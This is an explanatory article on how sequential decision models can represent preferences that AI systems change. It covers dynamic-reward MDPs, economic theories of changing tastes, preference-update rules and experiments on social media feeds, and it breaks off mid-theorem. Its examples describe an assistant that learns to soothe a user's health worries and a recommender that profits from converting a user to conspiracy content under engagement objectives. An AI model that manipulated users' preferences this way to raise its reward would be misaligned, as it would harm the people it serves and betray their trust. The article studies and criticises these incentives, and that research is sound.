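# Modeling how AI systems change what people want in sequential decision models

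## How can a person's changing preferences be written into a decision model?

A sequential decision model describes mathematically how an agent makes choices over time. The agent acts, its action changes the situation, and it acts again in the new one. AI researchers use these models to design systems that recommend videos or hold conversations, and economists use similar ones to study saving, consumption and addiction. When the agent is supposed to serve a person, the model must score outcomes from that person's point of view, usually with a single function that stays the same throughout.

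People acquire and lose tastes, and they often come to like what they see most. Some of this change would happen anyway, but some comes from the system, as when a recommender picks what someone watches every evening. From welfare economics in the 1970s to machine learning in the 2020s, researchers have tried to model these changes mathematically. Part of the task is to describe how a person's evaluations respond to what a system does. The harder part is to decide which version of those evaluations should count when the system can change the ones used to measure its success.

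### The standard model and its fixed reward

Most of this work starts from the Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states (the situations that can arise), a set of actions, transition probabilities, and a reward function. The transition probability T(s′ | s, a) is the chance of moving from state s to state s′ after action a, and the reward R(s, a, s′) is the number assigned to that step. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The horizon, H, is the number of steps whose rewards count. The best policy maximizes the expected sum of rewards over H steps.

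Suppose an assistant plans one person's dinners, and the pantry is either stocked or empty. Cooking from a stocked pantry scores 6 and empties it. With an empty pantry, the assistant can order takeaway, which scores 2, or send the person shopping, which scores −1 and restocks the pantry with probability 0.9. If the pantry starts empty and the horizon is one evening, takeaway is the better choice. With a horizon of two evenings, shopping first has an expected total of −1 + (0.9 × 6) + (0.1 × 2) = 4.6, while ordering twice gives 4, so the best policy begins with shopping even though the person is the same.

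The assistant's actions can change whether the pantry is empty or stocked, but not the rewards of 6 and 2. Someone who cooks for a month may stop enjoying takeaway, and someone who orders in for a month may lose interest in cooking, but this MDP cannot represent either change.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), the main recent treatment of the problem, opens with an example of changing preferences. Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any request she later makes for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that instruction and order her fast food. A single reward function can represent her earlier preferences, her later ones, or some blend of the two. The problem is worse because the assistant can influence what she wants. If its designers train it to maximize her future satisfaction, it may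 learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would then eat badly and be truly content, an outcome that would have horrified her at the start.

### A family of reward functions

To describe such cases, Carroll and colleagues define the dynamic-reward MDP (DR-MDP). It has five parts:

- S, the set of external states, such as the condition of the pantry.
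- Θ, the set of preference states. Each preference state θ fixes how the person evaluates outcomes at a given time. (The paper's own term is "cognitive state".)
- A, the set of actions open to the system.
- T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ), a joint transition function, which gives the probability of the next external state and the next preference state together.
- R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), one reward function for every θ in Θ.

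The joint transition function captures influence, because one action can change both the world and the person. The definition doesn't specify how exposure changes θ. Each reward function R_θ in the family can score any step, including one taken while the person has different preferences. The model can therefore represent how Alice, on the day of her resolution, judges a hamburger that she will cheerfully eat six months later.

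Carroll and colleagues treat R_θ as the reward function that the best available reward-learning method would produce if someone applied it to the person while they were in θ. Such methods infer a reward function from someone's choices or ratings, and would almost certainly give different results for the same person eighty years apart. For their analysis, the researchers assume that the designer already knows every reward function and how θ changes. They also restrict Θ to reachable preference states, those that can occur under at least one policy. The assumption of full knowledge is generous, but it suits their purpose because any difficulty that remains under it could not be removed by collecting more data.

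The formalism's reward functions score actions and external states, but not changes from one θ to another. The formalism can therefore represent a person's wish not to become a certain kind of person only indirectly, as a dislike of the actions that would bring about the change. Carroll and colleagues list this as a limitation.

### Bob and the conspiracy content

Their simplest example has one external state, which therefore drops out of the notation, and two preference states. Bob starts in θ_natural. At each step the system either shows him conspiracy content, which puts him in θ_influenced at the next step, or does nothing, which returns him to θ_natural. His two reward functions are:

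| Action at a given step | Score under R_natural | Score under R_influenced |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | −100 |
| Show conspiracy content | −100 | 100 |

At first, Bob does not want the system to show him the content, even if he becomes a believer. Once he is a believer, he wants the system to always show it to him, even at times when he might have stopped believing.

A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it maximizes the expected sum of R_θ over the whole horizon, where R_θ is used to evaluate every step regardless of the person's preference state at that step. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal with respect to every reachable θ.

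Bob's case meets that definition. Let k be the number of steps, out of H, at which the system shows the content. Under R_natural the total is 10(H − k) − 100k, or 10H − 110k, which is largest when k = 0. Under R_influenced it is 100k − 100(H − k), or 200k − 100H, which is largest when k = H. No policy can maximize both totals. This is also true of randomized policies, because both totals are linear in k, so their expected values follow the same formulas with k replaced by its expected value. Over ten steps, never showing the content scores 100 under R_natural and −1,000 under R_influenced. Always showing it scores −1,000 and 1,000, respectively. Showing it half the time scores −450 and 0, which are both below the maximum for that reward function.

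The ambiguity arises whatever the exact numbers are, as long as one Bob ranks doing nothing above the content and the other ranks them the opposite way. If Bob the believer also preferred to go without the content, a single policy would suit both versions of him, even though his preference state could still change. An ordinary MDP is a DR-MDP with only one θ, so it is never ambiguous in this sense. Preferences can therefore change without creating ambiguity, which arises when the best policy differs from one preference state to another.

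Bob's scores are invented. Carroll and colleagues defend them as plausible outputs of reward learning, because a man with a low opinion of conspiracy theorists might well report that he wouldn't want conspiracy content even if he became one. A plausible example is enough to show that such conflicts can exist, but how often real people's evaluations conflict this sharply is an empirical question.

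### Why enlarging the state does not settle the matter

People used to MDPs will want to make θ part of the state. With an enlarged state (s, θ) and a single reward function that depends on it, the problem becomes an ordinary MDP again.

Carroll and colleagues prove that a problem with changing preferences can technically be rewritten as a standard MDP, for any rule U that scores a complete trajectory, meaning the full record of states, preference states θ and actions. The new state is the history so far. The reward is zero at every step except the last, where it equals U of the whole history. The resulting MDP has the same optimal policies as the original problem under U. The drawback is that the state grows with the history, although for some rules adding only the current θ is enough.

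But the proof takes U as given, and enlarging the state does not supply it. During a step the person moves from θₜ to θₜ₊₁, and the modeler has to decide whether to score the step with one of these or with another θ, such as the one the person began with or the one they would have reached without the system. The obvious choice is θₜ, the person's preference state at that moment, and it is easy to use it without noticing that it is a choice. For Bob over three steps, this scoring gives −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 for showing the content every time and 30 for doing nothing, so the best policy under this scoring converts him. The sum leaves out the −100 that the unconverted Bob would give to each of the second and third steps.

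The sum also treats points from one Bob as exchangeable for points from the other. A defender of the sum might say that if conversion were so bad for Bob, his initial −100 should be larger, and should grow with the horizon until conversion no longer increased the total. Carroll and colleagues reply that this lets the first Bob set his score strategically in response to the second Bob's, who could then raise his own, and so on without end. This reply succeeds against the proposal to adjust the scores, but it does not show that a person's earlier and later evaluations cannot be compared. Someone who believes there is a fact about how well each moment goes for Bob can keep the sum and accept the conversion, but that belief is a philosophical commitment that does not follow from including θ in the state.

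### The same mathematics with a different story

Carroll and colleagues argue that we cannot tell from the structure of the problem whose evaluation should take priority, and they support this with a second story about the same model. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which leaves her energized, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. While she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energized, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, and she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she will be tired and will resent it.

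Diana's case has the same numbers and transitions as Bob's. Yet many readers who want the system to leave Bob alone will be somewhat inclined to have it nudge Diana, because her energized self seems to represent her better than her tired one does. If both reactions are right, any rule based only on the mathematical structure must get at least one case wrong, since it has to treat the two alike. The researchers illustrate this with a single model that starts at random in one story or the other.

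The evidence for the reversal is an appeal to intuition, and the intuition is clearer for Bob than for Diana. Carroll and colleagues judge steering Bob to be undesirable, but they consider nudging Diana only hard to assess and leaving her alone roughly acceptable. They also worry that nudging her could be paternalistic, since she may be within her rights not to want the bother. Still, the argument holds as long as the two cases might differ, which few people would deny.

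A stronger objection is that the model omits the facts that distinguish the two cases. If it matters that the content deceives Bob while the trainer tells Diana nothing false, then the model should include deception, and the two cases would no longer have the same structure. Carroll and colleagues accept this in principle, but answer that designers will rarely manage to identify every morally relevant fact and elicit it from people as rewards, so in practice two such cases could easily have the same structure in a system's model. On this reading, there may still be a right answer about Bob and another about Diana, but we can't find them by inspecting states, transitions and learned rewards that omit the distinguishing facts.

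### Preferences, beliefs, moods and habits

Some of those facts concern what kind of change has taken place. θ covers anything inside a person that affects how they evaluate a step, which is broader than the ordinary meaning of "preference". Bob may rate the content more highly because he has come to care about different things. Or he may care about the same things as before, but now believe that a secret group runs the government and want to keep up with what it does. In the second case his beliefs have changed but his underlying preferences have not, and accurate information might restore his old ranking. Diana's evaluation looks more like a mood or a bodily state, which rest may alter without anyone persuading her of anything, and which can change while her underlying preferences stay the same.

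Carroll and colleagues think that changes in belief, appetite and passing feelings should generally not count as changes in the reward function. They still include them in θ, because current reward-learning methods cannot reliably distinguish them from changes in the reward function. These methods use a choice model, which is an assumed rule linking what people prefer to the probability that they pick each option. The common one assumes that people have full information and tend to choose what they prefer, with some random error. If something else influences a choice and the model omits it, the method attributes its effect to the reward function. It may infer from a weak chess player's moves that the player is trying to lose, or from clicks on a misleading headline that the reader likes misleading headlines.

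Separating beliefs from preferences would help with Bob. A designer could include his beliefs in the state and score every step as he would if he had correct beliefs. The system would then gain nothing by misleading him, and if his conversion consisted purely of false beliefs, there would be no reason to count the scores he gives as a believer. But this requires the designer to make a value judgment, because Bob would not apply this standard himself while he held the false beliefs. It also doesn't help with Alice if she knows the health risks on both occasions and only weighs them differently.

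Habit can make behavior look like a settled taste when the person has merely stopped reconsidering. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, treat habit as a way of saving on the cost of decisions. Suppose a shopper buys one unit of a good per period, and searching for the best price costs C. The good costs p right after a search, and the price the shopper pays then rises by a fraction δ with each purchase until the next search. The cheapest plan is to search once every r purchases, where r is approximately √(2C/(δp)). If a search costs half the price of the good and δ is 1 percent, r is 10. For nine of every ten purchases, the shopper returns to the same seller without searching, and an observer who inferred fondness for that seller would be mistaken. The same applies to a viewer who keeps opening the first row of suggestions.

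### Changing tastes or accumulated experience?

Stigler and Becker's account of habit was part of a larger claim that economists should explain changes in behavior without assuming that tastes change. They were arguing against a common view, and a few economists had already tried to build a theory in which tastes do change. One was von Weizsäcker (1971), in *Notes on endogenous change of tastes*. He faced the same problem that Bob presents. Economists judge an economic system by how well it satisfies people's preferences, and it is unclear how to do this if the system changes those preferences. Von Weizsäcker (2005), in *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, recalls that his early paper proved a theorem only for a world with two goods, that many theorists doubted it would extend to more, and that nobody in economic theory followed it up. The later paper extends the theorem to any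 number of goods.

In the 2005 model a person's utility is U(x; q), where x is what they consume now and q, which corresponds to θ, stands for tastes formed by past consumption. Von Weizsäcker holds that utilities under different values of q are not comparable, so a rise in U that comes from a change in q has no economic meaning. He would therefore reject the sum that leads to converting Bob. Instead he asks whether each change is an improvement by the tastes the person holds when it happens, and whether a chain of such improvements could lead back to its starting point. If it could, calling them improvements would mean little. According to the abstract of von Weizsäcker (2014), *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability*, such chains never return to their starting point if and only if preferences are adaptive, which here means that tastes shift in favor of what the person already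 has.

Bob's tastes do shift that way, but the method cannot rank his two lives. In each life, he prefers the one he has to the other, and with only two options, no chain of improvements connects them.

Stigler and Becker avoid the difficulty by denying that the utility function changes. In their theory, people ultimately want "commodities" that they produce for themselves from goods, time and skill, rather than the goods themselves. For example, a listener produces music appreciation from hours of listening and a stock of "consumption capital" built up by earlier listening. As the stock grows, each hour yields more appreciation, so the effective price of appreciation falls and the listener consumes more of it, even though the utility function stays the same.

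Heroin has the opposite effect. Past use reduces the relevant capital, so euphoria becomes more expensive to produce and the user gets less of it. If demand for euphoria responds only weakly to its price, the user takes more heroin even as the euphoria declines. The same approach can model advertising. Suppose each unit of a product gives a household g(A) units of a commodity such as social prestige, where A is the amount of advertising. The effective price of prestige is then the product's price divided by g(A). Advertising that raises g lowers this effective price, so the household buys more even though its tastes haven't changed.

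One advantage of the redescription is that it applies a single standard to a whole life, so earlier and later periods can be compared. It also yields predictions that an appeal to changing tastes does not, because changes in price and income have to obey the theory of demand, whereas tastes offer what Stigler and Becker call "endless degrees of freedom". They infer, for example, that a tax on a harmfully addictive good will mostly take money from addicts, while a tax on a beneficially addictive one will mostly reduce consumption. They acknowledge that their thesis cannot be proved directly and say that economists should choose between the two views by how useful they are in analysis.

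Consumption capital plays the same formal role as θ in the enlarged state. Past experience changes it, it changes how much a person gets from an action, and a single fixed function assigns all the scores. An economist could say that Bob has a constant taste for understanding the world, or for feeling that he does, but starts without enough of the capital needed to enjoy conspiracy content. His first −100 is then a loss he takes while building that capital, and his gains make up for it by the third step. This account fits Bob's scores at each moment as well as changing preferences do, but it turns his standing objection to becoming a believer into a loss that a large enough gain can outweigh.

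This approach also hides the difference between true and false beliefs. Stigler and Becker note that advertising works in their model when the household believes, "correctly or incorrectly", that the product gives it more of what it wants. Truthful and deceptive advertisements therefore both appear as a lower effective price. That may be harmless for predicting sales, but it leaves out the main fact needed to judge the advertiser, which is whether the advertisement was truthful.

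They also say that a heroin user who accurately foresaw the consequences is better off than if someone had prevented the use. This argument depends on the same person foreseeing the change, choosing it and living with the result. In Bob's case, the system chooses the change, and Bob scores it at −100 before it happens, when he could still object.

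## How does exposure move a preference, in models and in people?

The DR-MDP does not specify how exposure changes a person's preference state, but researchers who study recommender systems have proposed specific rules. Most of them represent the preference state θ as a vector p, a list of numbers with one entry for each content attribute. Each item has a vector q of the same length, and the person's rating of the item is the inner product p·q, the sum of the products of matching entries.

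Suppose a viewer's preferences are p = (0.6, 0.8), where the first entry is for political commentary and the second is for cooking. The viewer rates a purely political video, q = (1, 0), at 0.6 and a pure cooking video, q = (0, 1), at 0.8. A transition rule is a formula that computes the viewer's next p from the current p and the latest video.

### Moving toward what one already likes

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, model biased assimilation, the tendency to move closer to views one already shares and further from views one rejects. They took the rule from mathematical work on opinion polarization. It has two parts:

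p̃ₜ₊₁ = pₜ + η(pₜ·qₜ)qₜ

pₜ₊₁ = p̃ₜ₊₁ / ‖p̃ₜ₊₁‖

The first line adds a multiple of the item vector qₜ to the person's preference vector pₜ. The multiple depends on the rating pₜ·qₜ, so p moves toward an item the person likes and away from one they dislike, and it moves further when the reaction is stronger. The step size η scales the effect of each item. The second line rescales the vector to length 1, so only its direction matters.

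Suppose η is 0.5 and a platform shows our viewer three political videos in a row:

| Videos seen | Vector before rescaling | Rating of politics | Rating of cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.600 | 0.800 |
| 1 | (0.900, 0.800) | 0.747 | 0.664 |
| 2 | (1.121, 0.664) | 0.860 | 0.510 |
| 3 | (1.290, 0.510) | 0.930 | 0.367 |

The viewer liked cooking better at the start but prefers politics after a single political video. A second viewer, who mildly dislikes politics and starts at (−0.6, 0.8), ends at (−0.930, 0.367) after the same three videos. Both viewers' ratings of cooking fall by more than half, although neither has seen anything about cooking. This happens because the model rescales preferences to a fixed length of 1, so a viewer who comes to like or dislike politics more strongly must feel less strongly about cooking.

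Dean and Morgenstern derive the whole path for a platform that always shows the same item:

(pₜ·q)⁻² − 1 = (1 + η)⁻²ᵗ × [(p₀·q)⁻² − 1]

The right-hand side shrinks toward zero, so the rating approaches 1 or −1. The person's preferences converge to q if they initially liked the item even slightly, and to −q if they disliked it. If people become less impressionable over time, so that the step size shrinks, their preferences converge to the same limit more slowly.

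When everyone sees the same item, this rule splits a population into two opposed groups. If personalized recommendations instead repeatedly give each person the available item closest to their tastes, the tastes of everyone near a given item converge to it. Dean and Morgenstern call this "mode collapse".

The rule also makes high ratings very easy to achieve. If the platform shows our first viewer political videos forever, the ratings fall short of the maximum of 1 by a total of only about 0.92, because the later ratings are nearly perfect. For cooking videos, the better match at the outset, the total is about 0.40. The difference stays at about half a point whether the platform shows a hundred videos or a million. Dean and Morgenstern prove that the total shortfall is bounded for any fixed item with a positive initial rating. A platform can therefore score well while knowing almost nothing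 about its users, since their preferences come to fit whatever it shows them.

### What it takes to keep preferences stable

Because high ratings are easy to reach, Dean and Morgenstern consider a second objective, which rewards the platform for keeping pₜ close to p₀. They measure closeness by pₜ·p₀, which starts at 1 and drops to 0.85 for our viewer after the three political videos.

Repeatedly showing a person the item that best matches their initial tastes still changes those tastes unless the match is exact. Cooking is the closer of our two items, but a steady supply of cooking videos would pull the viewer from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1). Dean and Morgenstern prove that under any fixed, inexact recommendation, the total departure from p₀ grows in proportion to the number of steps.

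They solve this by randomizing. If the platform shows item i with probability αᵢ, the average effect on p depends on the matrix C = Σᵢ αᵢqᵢqᵢᵀ. Preferences tend toward the direction C stretches most, its dominant eigenvector, so the platform should choose probabilities that make this direction p₀.

Alternating between pure politics and pure cooking does not achieve this. The viewer would converge to whichever appeared more often, and if both were equally likely, C would favor no direction. But suppose the catalog also has two mixed videos, at about (0.92, 0.39) and (0.12, 0.99), which lie 30 degrees to either side of the viewer's tastes. If the platform shows each half the time, C scales vectors by 0.75 along p₀ and by only 0.25 perpendicular to it, so a viewer who drifts to one side tends to come back.

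With the right mixture, the total departure from p₀ grows only logarithmically with time. The proof requires the step size to shrink over time, because with a constant step size each new item keeps shifting the person's preferences. It also requires that the catalog contain items spread around p₀ and close to it, and that the platform know p₀. Dean and Morgenstern show that the platform can in principle recover p₀ from ratings if the items shown cover every dimension of taste. However, the person's preferences are already moving while the platform collects the ratings, and they leave estimation from noisy ratings to future work.

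### Familiarity, surprise and return to a baseline

Biased assimilation is one plausible rule among many. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, argue that modelers should begin with effects that psychologists have documented, write each one as an equation, and check its predictions against data. They do this for three effects, up to the last step, which they leave undone. In the notation used here, their rules are:

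- **Mere exposure:** pₜ₊₁ − pₜ = γ(qₜ − pₜ). People come to like what they see often. In a 1968 course at Oregon State University, students were at first hostile to a participant covered entirely by a black bag, and later became friendly.
- **Operant conditioning:** pₜ₊₁ − pₜ = γ|σₜ|(sgn(σₜ)qₜ − pₜ). People return to what turned out better than expected and avoid what turned out worse. The surprise σₜ is the arctangent of the current rating minus a weighted average of earlier ones. (The formula printed in the paper has the opposite sign, which contradicts the accompanying explanation.)
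- **Hedonic adaptation:** pₜ₊₁ − pₜ = γ(p̄ − pₜ). Changes in happiness fade, and people drift back to a baseline p̄ whatever they see.

Here γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets the speed. None of the rules rescales p, so interests can grow or fade overall.

Mere exposure and biased assimilation move a preference in the same direction when a person likes the content, and in opposite directions when they dislike it. For example, the viewer at (−0.6, 0.8) dislikes politics. Under biased assimilation, each political video deepens the dislike. Under mere exposure with γ = 0.1, the rating rises from −0.6 to −0.44 after one video and turns positive after five. A modeler who picks the wrong rule would therefore expect a more varied feed to strengthen people's dislikes when it actually weakens them, or the reverse.

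When Curmei and colleagues simulated operant conditioning, interest rose and fell in cycles. If a system always shows the top-rated item, interest grows at first. Expectations then rise to match, the next slightly disappointing video counts as a negative surprise, and interest collapses until another topic takes over. The researchers found no such cycles in the psychological literature, and they treat the pattern as a reason to test or revise the formula. They also acknowledge that the theory behind the formula concerns behavior, so applying it to preferences is an extra assumption.

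Real people may be subject to several of these effects at once. If mere exposure works at a rate of 0.1 and hedonic adaptation at 0.01, endless exposure to one item moves a person ten elevenths of the way from their baseline to that item. Half of that shift remains 69 steps after the exposure stops. If adaptation is slow enough, someone's ratings can therefore show a lasting change even though their baseline never moved.

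### Choosing tastes that are easy to satisfy

In all of these rules, content acts on a passive person. Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, give people a say in the matter. In their economic theory, people adopt worldviews that shape how they judge their experiences. They assess a possible new worldview partly by its own standards and partly by those of the worldview they already have. A naive chooser, who expects to keep the new worldview for good, selects a worldview α′, together with an action x that is best under α′, to maximize

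(1 − λ)U(α′, x) + λU(α, x)

where α is the current worldview and λ is the weight it receives. Bernheim and colleagues call the underlying trait "mindset flexibility", and a flexible person has a low λ.

Bob's scores from the conspiracy example fit this formula. Suppose Bob can choose whether to watch the content. If he keeps his present outlook, he will watch nothing, which is worth 10. If he becomes a believer, he will watch it, which is worth 100(1 − λ) − 100λ, or 100 − 200λ, so he converts if λ is below 0.45. Once converted, he compares 100 for staying a believer with 10 − 110λ for going back, so he never goes back.

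If Bob's feed contains only the content and he has to watch it, keeping his outlook is worth −100, and converting is worth more for every λ below 1. Even a very rigid Bob converts, because that is the only way to enjoy what he will see anyway. On this theory, a system can change what people want just by controlling their options, without any persuasive material.

Bernheim and colleagues prove that naive choosers, who don't foresee their own later changes in worldview, never cycle between actions. Whenever they switch, the new action must be worth more under the new worldview than the old action was under the old one, so with finitely many actions the switching eventually stops. People who foresee their later changes can behave differently. If one worldview would make them happier whatever they do, they may move toward it in stages, through mixtures of the old worldview and the new.

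To use the theory in a simulated recommender, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, turned it into transition probabilities. The chance that a user moves from pₜ to some p′ is proportional to exp(βV), where

V = E[λ(pₜ·x) + (1 − λ)(p′·x)]

The average is over the content x that the user expects to see next, and β sets how reliably the user picks the more convenient tastes. The simulated users have λ = 0.9, so they are fairly rigid. They also overestimate how much they will see of whatever is most common now, so a feed with 60 percent politics and 40 percent cooking leads them to expect about 77 percent politics. Curmei and colleagues object to this use of the theory because it came with no discussion of whether users of recommender systems choose their preferences this way.

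People can also resist an influence they have noticed. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, describe an opinion as a single number x between −1 and 1. For a user without a social network, clicking on an item u leads to

xₖ = αx₀ + βxₖ₋₁ + (1 − α − β)u

Here α and β are fixed weights on the user's original opinion and their latest one. If the user does not click, only those two opinions determine the next one, weighted in the same ratio. If α and β are both 0.3, someone who starts at 0 and always clicks on content at 1 ends up at about 0.57. Once they stop clicking, their opinion moves halfway back to 0 at each step.

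The model's reactive users lower their probability of clicking whenever their opinion is too far from where it began. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that if the recommendations and the opinions of the user's contacts are far enough from the user's original opinion, this probability falls to zero, and the recommendations no longer affect the user directly. The user also misses content they would have enjoyed. The proof assumes that users can tell how far they have drifted and still want to go back. Bob the believer would not want to go back, since by then he is glad to have changed.

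### Laboratory experiments on liking

The closest thing to a direct measurement of p·q is an experiment in which people rate how much they like something before and after seeing it repeatedly. Curmei and colleagues review a number of these experiments, and for mere exposure they cite a survey of 200 studies, though much of that research used stimuli that meant nothing to the participants, such as Japanese characters for people who don't know Japanese. In one experiment closer to advertising, people repeatedly saw pictures of invented products in different proportions. Each additional exposure raised the rated attractiveness of the proportions by 0.2 points on a 7-point scale, but by only 0.03 points when the presentation drew attention to the product's unfamiliarity.

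The experiments they cite for hedonic adaptation also measured stated liking, and it went down:

| What people experienced | Time | Fall on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| A sticker they chose and put on an everyday object | Three days | 4.5 |
| An image from a web search | Six views of 10 seconds | 1.75 to 7.75, more with sentimental value |
| A song | From 10 seconds in to one minute in | 15 |
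| A painting | Three views of 15 seconds | About 12 |

These results can be consistent with the product experiment, since people may warm to unfamiliar things and tire of things they already enjoy. But no single rule above predicts both effects. The declines are also weak evidence for the hedonic adaptation equation, because it predicts a return to the baseline whatever the person sees, while someone who tires of a painting while looking at it may only be bored with that painting.

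The most relevant experiment that Curmei and colleagues found for operant conditioning measured only behavior. Participants chose between two online shops while the experimenter varied shipping costs, delivery times and prices, and a significant fraction followed these incentives. A shopper who switches to the store with cheaper delivery may want the same things as before, so the result is weak evidence about how preferences change.

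### Field experiments on social media feeds

Experiments on social media feeds last longer and use real content, but they mostly measure political attitudes. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, studied posts on X that express hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. They recruited US Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 completed the study. Participants installed a browser extension that used a language model to identify these posts and reordered feeds as they loaded. After three days without changes, the extension altered the treatment groups' feeds for seven days. In one experiment, with 727 people, it pushed these posts far down the feed. In the other, with 529, it added more of them, chosen to match the participant's own politics.

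The main outcome was warmth toward people in the opposing party, on a scale from 0 to 100 degrees. The day after the study ended, people who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who had seen more were 2.48 degrees colder than theirs. The researchers compare each effect to about three years of change in American attitudes. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95 percent confidence intervals of 0.15 to 4.06 and −4.79 to −0.17. *Science* published the study in 2025, and Northeastern Global News reports the published effects as about 2 points in each direction.

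The participants also answered short surveys inside the feed. Anger and sadness fell by 4 to 5 points out of 100 in the group shown fewer hostile posts and rose by about as much in the group shown more. A survey after the study found no significant effect on emotions. Piccardi and colleagues infer that the emotional effects were probably short-lived, which would fit hedonic adaptation. But the surveys in the feed asked how people felt at that moment, while the later one asked how often they had felt that way on social media during the past week.

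The experiment measured an attitude toward a group of people, which is part of θ in the broad sense but is not a ranking of outcomes. The cooling effect fits biased assimilation, since people moved further toward the hostility their own side was expressing. It fits mere exposure equally well, because the two rules make the same prediction for content that matches a person's existing views.

In the second experiment, the extension inserted an average of 10.9 extra posts a day, or about 76 in a week. Feelings about the other party moved by roughly 0.03 degrees per post, or 0.03 percent of the scale. In the experiment with invented products, each exposure moved ratings by about 3 percent of the scale, a hundred times as much. The comparison is crude, since people had held their political feelings for years and had never seen the products. Still, it suggests that a step size of 0.1 or 0.5 greatly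 exaggerates how fast settled political attitudes move.

Exposure to the other side's content would be a better test, because mere exposure and biased assimilation predict different effects there. Piccardi and colleagues note that large field experiments of this kind have found both decreases and increases in polarization. The rule may differ between people, or between kinds of content for the same person. Either would be a problem for a designer who wants one equation for all users.

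In other large experiments, run during the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed and, in a separate test, changed how much people saw from sources that shared their politics. Neither change had a detectable effect on polarization or political attitudes, according to a summary by Piccardi and colleagues.

A more recent experiment on X suggests one reason. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active US users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* puts the number of participants at 4,965. Among people who started with the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one moved opinions in a conservative direction. Gauthier and colleagues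 report that these users became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Their views on the war in Ukraine also shifted. People who switched from the algorithmic to the chronological feed showed no comparable change.

The Meta experiments turned the algorithm off for people who had used it for years. This would reveal little if the algorithm has its effect early and the effect lasts. But the finding does not show that Facebook's or Instagram's algorithm ever changed anyone's views.

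This study measured several kinds of outcome. The issues a person wants the government to put first are close to preferences. Opinions about the Trump investigations mix beliefs about what happened with judgments of it. Feelings toward the other party did not change significantly in either direction, although they did in the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues. The results are compatible because that experiment altered the amount of partisan hostility directly, while this study switched a whole ranking algorithm on or off.

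The direction of the shift is consistent with people moving toward whatever their feed contains. According to Nature Asia, the algorithm showed more conservative and activist posts and made traditional news outlets less prominent. A rule in which people always return to a fixed baseline fits less well, because people who left the algorithm did not measurably move back. However, seven weeks may be too short to detect a slow return.

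The effects may also persist because people changed which accounts they follow. People on the algorithmic feed were more likely to follow conservative activists, and Gauthier and colleagues found lasting effects on both followed accounts and attitudes. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, so someone who switches the algorithm off can still see content that it first brought to them. In a DR-MDP, the list of followed accounts is part of the external state s, outside the person's mind. Attitudes could therefore last because θ has changed and stays changed without further influence, or because s continues to influence it. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations only by resetting the list of followed accounts and checking whether the attitudes remained.

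## Why would maximizing engagement reward a system for changing what people want?

If exposure can shift preferences, a system that plans ahead may gain by shifting them. Many recommenders aim to maximize engagement, which engineers measure in clicks, likes or viewing time. Each click reflects the preferences a person has at that moment. Carroll and colleagues therefore argue that a recommender trained to maximize total engagement over many steps is in effect maximizing the real-time reward,

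Σₜ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

where the person's current preference state θₜ scores each step. For Bob and the conspiracy content, this is the sum that favored converting him over three steps.

### When converting Bob pays

With Bob's scores, always showing the content over H steps earns −100 + 100(H − 1), while doing nothing earns 10H:

| Horizon | Always show the content | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
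| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

The best policy leaves Bob alone at horizons of one and two, and converts him at every longer horizon.

Carroll and colleagues define the incentive in general, using inaction as the baseline policy. A policy influences the person if it changes the probabilities of the sequence θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on, compared with inaction. An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy influences the person. If even one optimal policy did not, a designer could choose that policy without doing worse on the objective. For Bob, every optimal policy is influencing once the horizon reaches three.

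If Bob objected more strongly, the system would need a longer horizon for converting him to increase total reward. If he scored the first exposure at −10,000, for example, converting him would still increase total reward at any horizon of 113 steps or more. Some systems have no fixed horizon and instead use a discount factor γ, which multiplies a reward's value by γ for each step of delay. With endless steps, converting the original Bob increases total discounted reward if γ is above 0.55, and converting the Bob who objects at −10,000 does so if γ is above about 0.991.

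The incentive can arise even when a person's earlier and later selves agree about what the system should do. Suppose a pep talk makes a user rate everything higher at the next step. She normally scores silence at 5 and a pep talk at 0, but after a pep talk she scores them at 20 and 15. She prefers silence in either state, so constant silence is the best policy under both of her reward functions. Over ten steps, silence earns a real-time reward of 50, while nine pep talks followed by one silence earn 140. Carroll and colleagues give a case like this as further evidence against using real-time reward as an objective.

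### A theorem about long horizons

Carroll and colleagues also prove a general result about finite DR-MDPs with deterministic transitions and only two preference states, θ_natural and θ_influenced. The result assumes that the person starts in θ_natural, moves to θ_influenced only if the system takes a particular influencing action in a particular state that it can reach, and can never go back.

Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average real-time reward per step that policy π earns in the long run, starting from external state s and preference state θ. Let s₀ be the initial external state and s′ the one that immediately follows the influencing action. The theorem states that if some policy π satisfies

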